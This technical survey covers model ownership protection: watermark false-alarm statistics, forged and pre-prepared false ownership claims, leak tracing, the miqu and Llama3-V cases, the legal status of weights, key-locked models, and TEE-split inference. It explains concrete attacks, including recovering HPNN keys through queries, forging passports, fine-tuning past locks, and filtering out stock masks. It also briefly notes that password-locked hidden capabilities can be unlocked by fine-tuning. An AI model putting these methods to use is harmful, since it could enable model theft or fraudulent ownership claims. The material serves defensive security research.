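Suppose an owner has 30 trigger images for a classifier with ten classes, and the suspect's service returns the secret label for 15 of them. If an unrelated model matches each trigger with probability p, its chance of matching at least m of M triggers is

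P = Σ C(M, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from m to M

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k triggers out of M. With p = 1/10, 15 or more matches out of 30 have a probability of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, or about 3.6 in 100 million. This is how often an unrelated model would match so well. It isn't the probability that the suspect is innocent, which also depends on the other evidence.

The figure assumes that p is 1/10 and that the matches are independent. Both hold if the owner drew every label at random and kept the list secret. Even if the suspect model labeled every picture "cat", it would match about three labels, because the randomness comes from the owner's draw.

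The assumptions fail when the labels are related to the pictures. If unrelated models therefore match 20% of the time, the probability of at least 15 matches rises to about 1 in 4,300. Dependence between triggers can raise it further. Suppose the 30 triggers are six sets of five similar pictures, and a model that matches one picture in a set matches all five. Each trigger still matches one time in ten, but matching three sets is enough to give 15 matches, which happens about 1.6% of the time.

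Fingerprints are especially prone to this problem because models trained on similar data make similar mistakes. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested several fingerprinting methods on 144 pairings of unrelated image classifiers. Although nobody was cheating, the IPGuard method wrongly reported copying in 30.6% of the pairings and the SAC method in 39.6%.

The Perinucleus scheme for language models builds the randomness in. For each question, the owner takes k plausible but uncommon answer words and secretly picks one. An unrelated model cannot favour all k words at once, so it matches with a probability of at most 1/k, whatever its training data. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, derive a limit on the false-alarm rate:

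P ≤ exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²)

They mostly used k = 3. With 30 questions and 15 matches, the limit is 0.19, which is too high to prove anything. With 300 questions and 150 matches, it is about 6 in 100 million. An owner therefore benefits from having many marks. They fitted 24,576 into an 8-billion-weight Llama model with little loss of quality.

Owners also rarely test just one suspect model. An owner who screens 10,000 unrelated models and requires 15 matches out of 30 should expect 0.00036 false alarms. If the owner lowers the requirement to 10 matches to catch copies that thieves have altered, the expected number of false alarms rises to between four and five. The usual correction is to divide the acceptable error rate by the number of models screened.

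Many public models are fine-tuned versions of a few originals. If one original matches by chance, most of its descendants will too. The average number of false alarms stays the same, but they come in clusters, and an owner could mistake a cluster for confirmation.

### Evidence chosen after the fact

None of these calculations apply if the claimant picks the evidence after seeing the suspect's model. In the earlier example of Uchida's watermark, one row of the secret key X gave a sum of −0.10, so the bit was 0. A claimant who wants a 1 can reverse every sign in that row, which makes the sum +0.10.

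A claimant can "find" any message in any network within seconds by drawing random rows for a key and reversing the wrong ones. The forged key looks just as random as an honest one. Forging triggers is even easier. The claimant sends the suspect's service 100 unusual pictures, writes down the answers, and presents the pictures and answers as a secret list.

A dated commitment prevents this. Before releasing the model, the owner computes a hash of the model, the key or triggers, the expected answers, the owner's name and a random number, and publishes the hash somewhere that reliably records the date. The hash does not reveal its inputs, and the owner cannot change them later. In a dispute, the owner gives the judge the original data, and the judge recomputes the hash. The judge should also ask how many commitments the owner has published, because someone who had published millions could reveal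 only the one that happened to match.

*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025) introduces NeuralMark, which makes forgery harder by deriving the message from the key. The owner draws a random key K and hashes it to get a 256-bit message, b = H(K). Changing one number in K unpredictably changes about half the bits, so a claimant can no longer adjust the key until it gives the desired message.

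The bits also determine which weights carry the message. The owner repeats the bits along a layer's weights, keeps the weights that line up with a 1, and filters the remaining weights the same way, for four rounds by default. With the short message 1010, two rounds would reduce 16 weights to four. A rival whose message was 0110 would end up with four entirely different weights. Without this step, a claimant could hash any simple key and then choose weights whose signs happened to match the result.

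The owner must match at least 227 of the 256 bits. A random forged key has less than a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of doing so. Yao and colleagues fitted forged keys to Uchida's scheme and a later variant, and those keys matched every bit. They tried only ten random forgeries against NeuralMark, because they considered a fitted forgery infeasible. Those matched about 49% of the bits, no better than chance.

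NeuralMark also survived attempts to overwrite it. When a thief embedded a second message at 1,000 times the normal strength, every original bit remained readable, compared with 54% for Uchida's scheme. But the attacks considered in the paper do not include reordering neurons, which would put the wrong weights in the positions that the filter selects.

### False claims made in advance

A date on the evidence proves only that the evidence is older than the suspect's model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that a dishonest claimant can prepare evidence that will match models nobody has trained yet.

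The false claims used adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes that make a network give a wrong answer. Such changes often work on other networks that learned a similar task. The claimant trains a model and a few helper models, alters 100 pictures until all of them tend to give the same wrong labels, and publishes a dated commitment. When a competitor later releases an independent model, it makes many of the same mistakes, and the claimant accuses the competitor of theft.

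The judge must decide how many matches count as proof. Liu, Zhang and colleagues considered a middle threshold, halfway between the results of innocent models and those of real copies, and a strict one, set at the lowest result of any real copy. The table covers five of the six schemes they attacked. Adi's triggers have random labels. EWE and Blind Watermark use altered versions of ordinary pictures. DAWN gives customers a few wrong answers, so that an imitation trained on its answers will inherit the mistakes. Lukas's fingerprint uses adversarial examples meant to work only on copies. The accused model had a different architecture from the claimant's and was trained on pictures from a separate part of the CIFAR-10 collection.

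| Scheme | Middle threshold | Strict threshold | Innocent model's matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | 29% | 48% | 94% |
| EWE | 33% | 64% | 69% |
| Blind Watermark | 62% | 100% | 94% |
| DAWN | 39% | 76% | 69% |
| Lukas | 58% | 87% | 94% |

The innocent model failed every test at the middle threshold. Liu, Zhang and colleagues write that only Blind Watermark resisted at the strict threshold, but DAWN also did in this test.

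They also tried to claim the model behind Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service, without knowing its architecture or training data. Rekognition's output matched about 68% of the forged labels, which is above the strict threshold for all five schemes in the table. Training the two helper models took just over an hour each, and preparing the pictures took around ten minutes. The claimant needs training data similar to the competitor's, which may protect models trained on rare or private data. These experiments covered only image classifiers.

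One remedy is for the judge to train several control models and run the claimant's triggers on them. If the controls look stolen too, the judge rejects the claim. This works only with dated commitments, because a claimant who can query the accused model before committing to triggers can make ones that fool only that model. A claimant who files many disputes could also learn how the controls behave, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest limiting the number of disputes or charging for them. The judge could choose the triggers instead, but a watermark owner would then have to involve the judge before every release.

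A developer can also train its model to resist adversarial examples. In one test, this reduced false matches from 94% to 33%, but it lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1% and made training 3 to 30 times longer. The 33% rate is still above the middle threshold for Adi's triggers.

FIT-Print addresses a related way to fake a fingerprint match. Many methods check only whether two models respond similarly to the same pictures. Shao and colleagues made pictures so easy that any competent classifier would answer them confidently, and unrelated models then looked about as similar as real copies. FIT-Print requires the owner to register a target beforehand, such as a 16-by-16 black-and-white logo (256 bits), and then to find changes to pictures that make the model's outputs reproduce it.

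In one version, each bit comes from a pair of pictures, one original and one altered. The bit is 1 if the model's two lists of output scores have a cosine similarity of at least 0.924. If random bits would match half the time, the owner can allow up to 80 errors in 256 and keep the false-alarm probability near one in a billion. In tests, the method recognised all 48 copies and altered versions and gave no false alarms in the 144 unrelated pairings. With so few pairings, the true false-alarm rate could still be around 2%.

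The one-in-a-billion figure assumes that pictures are chosen at random, so it does not cover deliberate fraud. Shao and colleagues therefore tried to make pictures that would also spell the logo on unrelated models, and had little success. Making many models give similar answers is easier than making them all produce the same 256 chosen bits.

### Tracing a leak to one customer

An owner who licenses the same model to many customers may recognise a leaked copy but not know who leaked it. Giving each customer's copy a different mark solves this, but training a separate model for every customer would cost too much.

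*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes PPMoE, which assembles each customer's mark from ready-made parts. Each customer gets a codeword such as 31020501, with eight positions and six possible symbols in each. The owner trains one small weight change for every symbol in every position, 48 in all, and adds the eight that match a customer's codeword to that customer's copy. These 48 parts can make 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, different codewords.

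In a mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses the experts for each token. When a prompt starts with one of the owner's secret triggers, the added weights push the router towards a particular group of experts, and that group reveals one symbol. Liu, Shin and Wang traced copies with up to 100% accuracy when they could read the weights, and at least 98.8% when they used the probabilities of output tokens.

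Customers can attack the marks by comparing copies. If two customers subtract one model's weights from the other's, only the differences between their marks remain. If their codewords begin 3102 and 3405, for example, the subtraction reveals the second and fourth positions but not the first and third, where the symbols match. The customers can then average their weights, which weakens both marks wherever they differ, or take some layers from one copy and some from the other. *BlackCATT* (2026) tested both attacks on models that several parties train together, and found that ordinary marks for each copy were not enough to trace the leak.

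Colluders who sell access to the model can also send each query to all their copies and refuse to answer when the copies disagree. An owner can prepare for this by giving each mark to a random half of the customers. With 24,576 marks, ten colluders would still have about 24 in common, and their service's answers would reveal those. An innocent customer would have a chance of about 1 in 17 million of having all 24.

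PPMoE uses Tardos codes, which apply a similar idea to codewords. The owner draws the symbols at random, with some rarer than others, and suspects customers who share unusually many of the leaked copy's symbols, particularly the rare ones. The code's length must grow with the square of the number of colluders it should withstand. Eight-symbol codewords that also resist collusion can therefore serve far fewer than 1.7 million customers.

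Tracing also comes too late to stop the leak. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes marks that break any model merged from several copies. Reordering the neurons differently in each copy would have a similar effect, because averaging the copies would then mix unrelated neurons. But colluders could match up the neurons first, as defenders do to restore a reordered network.

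### The leaked miqu-1-70b and the withdrawn Llama3-V

In late January 2024, someone calling themselves "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It used the same prompt format as Mistral's models and did unusually well on benchmarks, so people guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized". VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed the leak and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He said that the leaked copy was quantized and watermarked, but his statement did not mention whether the watermark identified the customer.

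Mensch also said that Mistral had built the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues later checked this in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Their test of whether miqu and Llama 2 70B were independent gave a p-value of 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can represent at full precision. For Llama 2 and the separately trained Llama 3.1 70B, the value was 0.57. The match is overwhelming, but it shows only that miqu and Llama 2 have a common origin. Someone who knew nothing else might have concluded that the leaked model belonged to Meta.

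The Llama3-V case depended on what the model had learned from unpublished data. A small team including two Stanford students released Llama3-V, which can interpret images, in May 2024. A user called pzc163, in *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*, pointed out that its structure and code matched those of a Chinese open model except for renamed variables. OpenBMB, the group behind the Chinese model, then found that Llama3-V's weights ran correctly with OpenBMB's code after the variable names were changed.

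Llama3-V could have had similar code but independently trained weights. OpenBMB had stronger evidence because it had trained its model to read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo strips, using scans it had not published. It tested several models on 1,000 images of these characters. Llama3-V and OpenBMB's model gave identical answers for 87% of the images, while no other pair of models agreed on any image.

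The errors were stronger evidence than the overall agreement. Llama3-V got 236 images wrong and OpenBMB's model got 194 wrong, and 182 of these were the same images. Both models were right on 752 images, so the 87% agreement means that they also gave the same wrong answer about 118 times. Two unrelated models may both misread a faded character, but they would rarely give the same wrong answer so often.

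The two students apologised and admitted that their architecture was "very similar", according to Peng, in *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) adds that the director of Stanford's AI laboratory condemned the plagiarism. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, describe the case as a failure to credit the original and say the team withdrew the model. An admission settled both this case and the previous one, without a formal ownership test.

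### What the law protects

Trade-secret law is the best legal fit for weights that are kept secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights on a guarded server can qualify until the owner publishes them. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. His case concerned Google's AI chips and computing systems, not model weights.

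The Act allows reverse engineering, which could help someone who copies a model from its answers. But in *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that using a bot to collect huge numbers of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. An AI company could make the same argument about distillation through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

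A contract can forbid copying, sharing or distillation, whether or not the weights are secret. It binds only those who agreed to it, so Mistral's agreement with its customer would not bind strangers who downloaded miqu. US copyright law can also override contract terms that restrict copying. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California rejected X's contract claim over the copying of its users' public posts for this reason. The ruling does not settle whether the same reasoning extends to a ban on training with a model's answers.

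A Chinese court has used unfair-competition law to protect a model itself. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, over a neural network that turns photographs into comic-style drawings. The company behind a rival camera app, B612, had used a model with essentially the same structure and parameters. The court held that the structure and parameters came from Douyin's investment and gave it a competitive advantage that the general clause of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law protects. Under that reasoning, an owner doesn't have to prove that the weights are secret or that a human author wrote them.

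Copyright is the least certain protection. The US Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that effort alone does not earn copyright, so the cost of training a model does not by itself justify copyright in its weights. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted, and the Supreme Court declined to review the case in March 2026. Neither case was about weights. Owners can argue that weights have human authors because people choose the data, the architecture and the training method, but an automatic procedure sets the individual weights.

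This uncertainty matters most for models with open weights, whose owners have given up secrecy and rely on licences. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court allowed a programmer to enforce the conditions of an open-source licence through copyright. If copyright does not cover weights, someone who violates an open model's licence may have broken only a contract, and may argue that they never agreed to one.

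## Weights that work only with a key

A lock is meant to make stealing a model pointless, because the weights give good answers only with a secret key. Watermarks, fingerprints and lawsuits help only after a theft. Researchers have put less work into locks than into ownership evidence. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a survey of image and video models, calls preventive protections "much less developed".

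Oesch and colleagues distinguish three ways an attacker can exploit a locked model. The attacker can copy the locked file and run it as it is, recover usable weights from it, or keep sending queries to a device that holds the key. A lock may stop simple copying without preventing the other two.

### Key bits that flip neurons

Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, proposed the hardware protected neural network (HPNN). The owner publishes the weights for anyone to download, but only chips with a built-in secret key can run them properly. Each bit K of the key controls the sign of a neuron's sum before it reaches the ReLU:

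z = (−1)ᴷ(w · x + b)

If K is 0, the neuron works normally. If K is 1, the chip reverses the sign. Suppose the two-neuron network from the first section has a key bit of 1 on its first hidden neuron, and the published file gives that neuron the weights (−1, −2) and a bias of 1. For the input (2, 1), the results are:

| | Chip with the key | Ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron's sum | −3, flipped to 3 | −3 |
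| First neuron after ReLU | 3 | 0 |
| Second neuron after ReLU | 6 | 6 |
| Output | 4·3 + 2·6 + 1 = 25 | 4·0 + 2·6 + 1 = 13 |

The owner picks the key at random and trains the network with the flips in place, so the weights adapt to them. A thief cannot tell from a neuron's weights whether its sign should be flipped, and 128 locked neurons allow 2¹²⁸ combinations of flips. Chakraborty and colleagues report that accuracy fell by between 73% and 80% without the key.

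*RBNN* (2021) points out that the owner needs the key during training, so giving each customer a different key would mean training a different model for each. If all the chips share one key, the owner can't tell from a leaked key who leaked it. *RBNN* describes another lock, which takes its key from small manufacturing differences in a device's memory cells. This key differs from chip to chip, and the device doesn't need secure storage for it.

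### Recovering the key through queries

Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), recovered HPNN keys without opening the chip. Their attacker has the published weights and one authorised device, which returns numerical scores for any input. The attacker needs no training data.

The attack uses the bend where a ReLU switches on. Reversing a neuron's sign doesn't move the bend, because the neuron's weighted sum is zero there either way. The attacker can therefore calculate the bend's position from the published weights and query the device on both sides of it.

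In the example above, the first neuron's sum is zero at the input (1, 0), where the device returns 9. The attacker then moves in a direction that changes the first neuron's sum but not the second's. At (1.01, 0.03), the published weights give the first neuron a sum of −0.07. An unflipped ReLU would turn this into zero and leave the output at 9, but the device returns 9.28. At (0.99, −0.03), where the sum is +0.07, the device returns 9. The neuron is active when its published sum is negative instead of positive, so its key bit must be 1.

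The attacker recovers the key one layer at a time, because the position of a bend depends only on the keys of earlier layers. Sometimes no input change affects one neuron alone, for instance when a layer has more neurons than an earlier one. The attacker then replaces each unknown sign with an adjustable number between −1 and 1, and trains these numbers until the copy's outputs match the device's. To check the result, the attacker predicts where the next layer's bends should be and looks for them in the device's outputs. If they are missing, the attacker flips the least certain signs and tries again.

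Li, Zhao and colleagues recovered every key bit in all 12 of their tests. The table shows six of those tests, along with the average accuracy for 16 random wrong keys.

| Network | Key bits | Accuracy, right key | Accuracy, wrong keys | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | 32 | 98.1% | 27.6% | 156 | 0.2 seconds |
| Small fully connected network | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 444 | 0.4 seconds |
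| LeNet | 32 | 99.0% | 86.7% | 1,166 | 6 seconds |
| LeNet | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 1,464 | 10 seconds |
| ResNet-18 | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 122,744 | 21 minutes |
| Vision transformer | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 95,808 | 1 hour 52 minutes |

The query counts for the small network equal three times the number of key bits, plus 60. Someone who owns the device and can run it day and night can make even 122,744 queries with little difficulty.

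A more basic problem is that a thief could run the locked ResNet-18 with a random key and lose only 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. Each key bit controlled one neuron in these tests, so 196 bits left most of a large network unlocked. Chakraborty and colleagues measured much bigger losses, which suggests that a lock has to cover far more of the network, or cover it more cleverly. Huang and colleagues describe NNSplitter, which reduces an unauthorised copy's accuracy to 10% by withholding only 0.002% of the weights.

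The attack needs numerical scores, so a device that returned only a label would at least force the attacker to find another method. Li, Zhao and colleagues expect simple variants of HPNN to fail in the same way, including ones that multiply a neuron's sum by a secret number instead of reversing its sign.

### Restoring a locked model by fine-tuning

A thief without an authorised device can fine-tune the locked weights until they work without the key. How well this works depends on the lock and on how much suitable data the thief has.

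*Deep-Lock* (Alam, Saha and colleagues, 2020) encrypts each weight with its own key, derived from one master key. It combines the weight and its key bit by bit, then replaces the result using a substitution table from the standard cipher AES. The device reverses these steps for every query. With a wrong key, the network does no better than guessing.

*A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (2021) scrambles the images instead. The owner trains the network on images altered with a secret key, for example by inverting some of the pixels, and an authorised user must alter each new image the same way.

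| Lock | Pictures | Images available to the thief | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPNN | Fashion-MNIST | 6,000 (10% of the training set) | 82.4% |
| HPNN | CIFAR-10 | 5,000 (10%) | 78.5% |
| Deep-Lock | CIFAR-10 | 5,000 (10%) | About 10% (chance) |
| Inverted pixels | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10.6% |
| Inverted pixels | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 47.4% |
| Inverted pixels | CIFAR-10 | 10,000 (20%) | 87.1% |
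| Inverted pixels | CIFAR-100 | 10,000 (20%) | 60.7% |

Deep-Lock's result shows that the encrypted weights are a very poor starting point, but a thief with 5,000 labelled images could discard them and train a new network. The restored model should therefore be compared with one trained from scratch on the same images. If they perform equally well, the stolen weights did not help the thief. According to Li, Zhao and colleagues, fine-tuning from a wrong key in the HPNN experiments took more computation than training from scratch. Fine-tuning would still help a thief who had plenty of computing power but little data, if the locked weights made up for the missing data.

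### Passports and how to forge them

Many networks follow each layer with a normalisation step that multiplies every neuron's values by a scale γ and adds a shift β. The file normally stores both numbers. Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, left them out and had the network calculate them from secret inputs called passports:

γ = average(W ∗ P_γ),  β = average(W ∗ P_β)

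Here W ∗ P means running the layer's own filters W over the passport P. If a filter has only two weights, (2, −1), and the passport is (3, 1), the scale is 2·3 − 1·1 = 5. A thief who guesses the passport (1, 4) gets a scale of −2, which flips the sign of the filter's output and shrinks it.

In one version, the customer receives the passport with the model and needs it for every input. In other versions, the owner keeps the passport and the model runs without it, so the passport proves ownership but does not lock the model.

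The weakness is that the network needs only γ and β, so a thief who learns them can write them into the file and no longer needs the passport. The thief can also construct a passport to show a judge, because many passports give the same scale. In the example, (0, −5) and (2.5, 0) both give 5.

Fan, Ng and Chan made forgery harder by hiding the owner's signature in the signs of the scales, so a rival claimant needs different signs that still give good accuracy. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023) found such signs in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* by placing a small trainable block in front of the scales and shifts and training it on less than 10% of the original data. With their forged passports, the network's accuracy was within 2% of its accuracy with the real one, which undermines the passport both as a lock and as evidence.

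### Locks tied to a subject or an app

An owner may want a model to work for anyone, but only on one kind of data. Wang and colleagues introduced non-transferable learning for this purpose in 2022. Training lowers the model's error on authorised data, such as photographs, and raises it on other data, such as sketches of the same objects. A cap on the second goal prevents training from sacrificing accuracy on photographs to reduce accuracy on sketches.

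In *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile* (2024), Hong, Shen and Liu restored much of the ability that the barrier had removed by fine-tuning the model to handle authorised images distorted in various ways. They used only 10% of the authorised data and no examples from the blocked domain. The barrier also does not stop a thief from using the model for its authorised purpose.

Huang and colleagues describe MMGuard, which ties a model to one Android app. It alters selected layers so that they need a key derived from the app's digital signature, and it does not start if someone has changed the model. It worked on 37 of 43 apps and added about 0.45 seconds to the model's start-up time. But the code that derives the key runs on the phone, where the user can study and modify it.

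### Public and private tiers in one language model

The simplest lock for a language model is a password in the prompt. Developers train the model to show a skill only when the prompt contains the password. But the skill remains in the weights, and Greenblatt and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning on a few demonstrations unlocks it.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a key that rearranges the model's weights. Anyone can use the model as published. The key is a list of neurons and parts of attention layers to swap between layers, affecting about 5% of the weights. Unlike a function-preserving transformation, these swaps change what the model does and unlock private abilities.

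The owner has to train the model for both arrangements from the beginning. During initial training, the swappable weights learn only from the keyed arrangement, while the others learn from both, so the public model learns not to depend on the swappable ones. The owner then freezes the other 95% and trains the swappable weights on private data by minimising

L = L_private + β · KL(public model before ‖ public model now)

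L_private is the keyed model's error on the private data. The KL term measures how far the public model's word probabilities have drifted, and β (unrelated to the shift in a passport layer) sets how strongly to penalise that drift. Running the keyed arrangement at every twentieth step of initial training was enough, and added about 5% to the computation.

A model with 650 million weights learned Spanish in its keyed arrangement but did not improve in Spanish in its public arrangement. A model with 180 million weights memorised 400 invented biographies, recalling all of them with the key and none without it. Three separate keys also worked in one model, adding German, Turkish and Spanish in turn, so an owner could give each group of users a different level of access.

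El Feghali and colleagues then tried to extract the hidden biographies. Fine-tuning the public model on half of them revealed nothing about the other half, even after 100 passes through the data. Applying 90% of the correct swaps also recovered almost nothing. They contrast this with password-locked models, but the comparison unfairly favors their method because invented facts about one person cannot help anyone guess facts about another. A thief can teach the public model a skill such as following instructions with ordinary training data, without using the hidden version. They did not test whether that would be harder than usual.

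They also list a systematic search for the swaps among the attacks they did not try. The keyed model also writes good English, so if each correct swap made the text slightly more fluent, a thief could use fluency to find the swaps one by one. Private training also leaves traces, and a simple test based on weight size could partly identify which weights the key moves.

The key for the larger model is only 13 kilobytes, so it is easy to distribute and to leak. The owner cannot revoke a leaked key, because the weights it unlocks are already public. The owner must therefore either trust every customer who holds a key or store the key in hardware that customers cannot read.

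| Scheme | Stops use of the copied file? | Stops recovery of usable weights? | Stops querying of an authorised device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPNN | Only if the key affects enough of the network | No; queries reveal the key | No |
| Deep-Lock | Yes, in tests on small image networks | Resisted fine-tuning; exposed if an attacker reads the key or the decrypted weights | No |
| Scrambled pictures | Yes | No, if the thief has enough data | No |
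| Passports | Yes, if the passport stays secret | No; forged passports work | No |
| Non-transferable learning | Only outside the authorised domain | No; fine-tuning restores much of the rest | No |
| MMGuard | Yes, outside the app | Not if the thief extracts the key from the app | No |
| Tiered language model | Protects private abilities only | Yes for memorised facts in limited tests; unknown for skills | No |

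No lock of this kind can stop someone from querying an authorised device, because the device exists to answer queries. A thief can train a student model on its answers without needing the key.

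## Splitting a model between a secure area and an untrusted processor

The simplest way to protect a model on someone else's device is to run all of it inside a TEE, but the TEEs in phones and laptops are slow and have little memory. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) lists 16 to 64 MB of secure memory for Arm's TrustZone and about 128 MB for the first version of Intel's SGX. A single weight table in one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B takes up 112 MB.

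These TEEs also run on the main processor, which multiplies large matrices far more slowly than a graphics processor (GPU). Measurements in *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) imply that image networks took roughly 20 to 40 times as long inside SGX as on an unprotected laptop GPU. Server processors with built-in matrix hardware do better. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports that they can run a model with 7 billion weights at a workable speed inside a TEE, but that memory bandwidth limits them at 70 billion. Some server GPUs now have their own TEE, but those in phones and laptops generally do not.

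Partitioned inference is a compromise that runs part of a model inside a TEE and the rest on an ordinary, untrusted processor. The designs in this section assume that nobody can break into the TEE. The attacker controls the device and can read everything outside the TEE and everything that passes in or out of it.

### Keeping selected layers inside

DarkneTZ (2020) keeps a network's last few layers in the TEE and leaves the rest readable. Other designs hide the first layers or some in the middle. In each case, the owner hopes the visible layers are of little use without the hidden ones.

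Attackers can often closely approximate the hidden layers, because many owners start from a public model and fine-tune it. An attacker who recognises the public model can use its layers in place of the hidden ones, then train the result briefly on a small amount of data. Ziqi Zhang and colleagues tested existing designs against attacks of this kind in *No Privacy Left Outside* (2024) and found them much less safe than their designers believed. The best place to split a model also varied across models and datasets, so an owner could not follow a general rule.

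TEESlice splits the model before training. The public model stays outside the TEE unchanged, and the owner trains small private slices that run only inside it. The weights outside are therefore ones the attacker could download anyway. The owner has to train a new model, and its accuracy may differ from the original's. In Mao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, using TEESlice lowered accuracy from 95.3% to 93.5% for ResNet-18 but raised it from 82.2% to 84.7% for AlexNet, an older network.

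### Masking inputs and checking answers

Slalom, the design by Tramèr and Boneh that leaves the weights visible to the GPU, keeps only the cheap steps, such as ReLU, inside the TEE. The GPU does the large multiplications, and the TEE can hide the user's data from it by adding a random mask r to the input x:

x̂ = x + r,  Wx̂ − Wr = Wx

For example, the two-neuron network from the first section has the weights (1, 2) and (3, −1). For the input (2, 1), the sums before the biases are 4 and 5. If the mask is (7, 4), the GPU receives (9, 5) and returns (19, 22). The TEE subtracts (15, 17), the result for the mask alone, to get (4, 5). Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime number, so that a uniformly random mask makes every input look equally likely.

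The TEE also needs to know that the GPU did the multiplication correctly. It picks a secret list of numbers s and calculates sW once. For any input x and answer y, it then checks whether

s · y = (sW) · x

With s = (5, 2), sW is (11, 8). The right answer, (4, 5), gives 5·4 + 2·5 = 30, which equals 11·2 + 8·1. A wrong answer of (4, 6) gives 32, so it fails the check. Because s never leaves the TEE, a cheating GPU has almost no chance of finding a wrong answer that passes.

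Calculating Wr takes as much work as the multiplication that Slalom moves out of the TEE, so Slalom does it in advance. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021) notes that such masking takes a lot of time and memory, which TEEs have little of. Mao and colleagues report that Slalom slows ResNet-18 by a factor of 14.

Language models add another difficulty. Their attention layers multiply two tables, Q and K, that both depend on the user's text. If the TEE masks these with R and S, the GPU computes

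(Q + R)(K + S)ᵀ = QKᵀ + QSᵀ + RKᵀ + RSᵀ

The TEE cannot compute the two middle terms in advance, because Q and K depend on the input text. *Securing Transformer-based AI Execution via Unified TEE and Crypto-protected Accelerators* (2025) lists this as a main obstacle to moving more work out of the TEE.

### Disguising the weights

Later designs also try to hide the weights, in three steps that Saini and colleagues call mask, offload and restore. The TEE gives the GPU a disguised table W̃ = O(W). The GPU multiplies the data X by it. The TEE then applies a recovery step R for which

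R(XW̃) = XW

The recovery step has to take much less computation than the original multiplication. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* why the most obvious disguise, adding a full table of random numbers to W, fails this requirement. It would hide W well, but the TEE would have to multiply X by that table to remove its effect, which takes as long as computing XW. Designers therefore use disguises with a simple structure.

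| System | Disguise | How the TEE restores the result |
|---|---|---|
| Soter (2022) | Multiplies a layer's weights by a secret number | Divides by that number |
| ShadowNet (2023) | Transforms the filters of an image network and masks the input | Subtracts the mask's effect and reverses the transformation |
| TransLinkGuard (2024) | Reorders the weights secretly | Reorders the data to match |
| TSQP (2025) | Rescales the weights of a quantized network | Reverses the scaling |

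TransLinkGuard has to reorder the data inside the TEE without revealing the order. If the attacker saw the same numbers go in and come out in different positions, the order would be obvious. The TEE therefore adds a mask m to the data a before applying the secret reordering ρ. Here the data are rows, multiplied from the left:

a″ = (a + m)ρ,  a″(ρᵀW) = (a + m)W,  (a + m)W − mW = aW

The GPU holds only the reordered weights ρᵀW. When it multiplies the reordered input by these weights, the two reorderings cancel. The TEE then subtracts mW, the term introduced by adding the mask m to the input, to get the right result.

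### Masks made from a small stock

The security of this step depends on where mW comes from. If the TEE draws a fresh mask every time, it has to load the whole weight table and multiply the mask by it. Saini and colleagues measured this for Llama 3 8B and found that, with a 128-token prompt, the first word of the answer took 187 seconds.

A much faster method is to prepare a small stock of K masks n₁ to n_K, along with their effects, when the system starts. The TEE then mixes them in random proportions α:

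m = Σ αᵢnᵢ,  mW = Σ αᵢ(nᵢW)

With K = 10, the first word appeared after 3.61 seconds, and the memory needed per layer fell from about 224 MB to 0.7 MB. A TEE with 128 MB could hold at most about 56 masks per layer for this model, and fewer if it also had to store anything else.

A mask for this layer has 14,336 entries, but every mask made from the stock lies in the same K-dimensional space. An attacker can learn that space and filter it out. For example, a toy system might have three positions and one stored mask, (1, 2, 4), which it multiplies by a new random number each time. Its secret reordering moves the third number to the front. The attacker controls everything outside the TEE, so they can send in zeros and see the reordered mask by itself. The results might be (8, 2, 4) and then (12, 3, 6), both multiples of (4, 1, 2).

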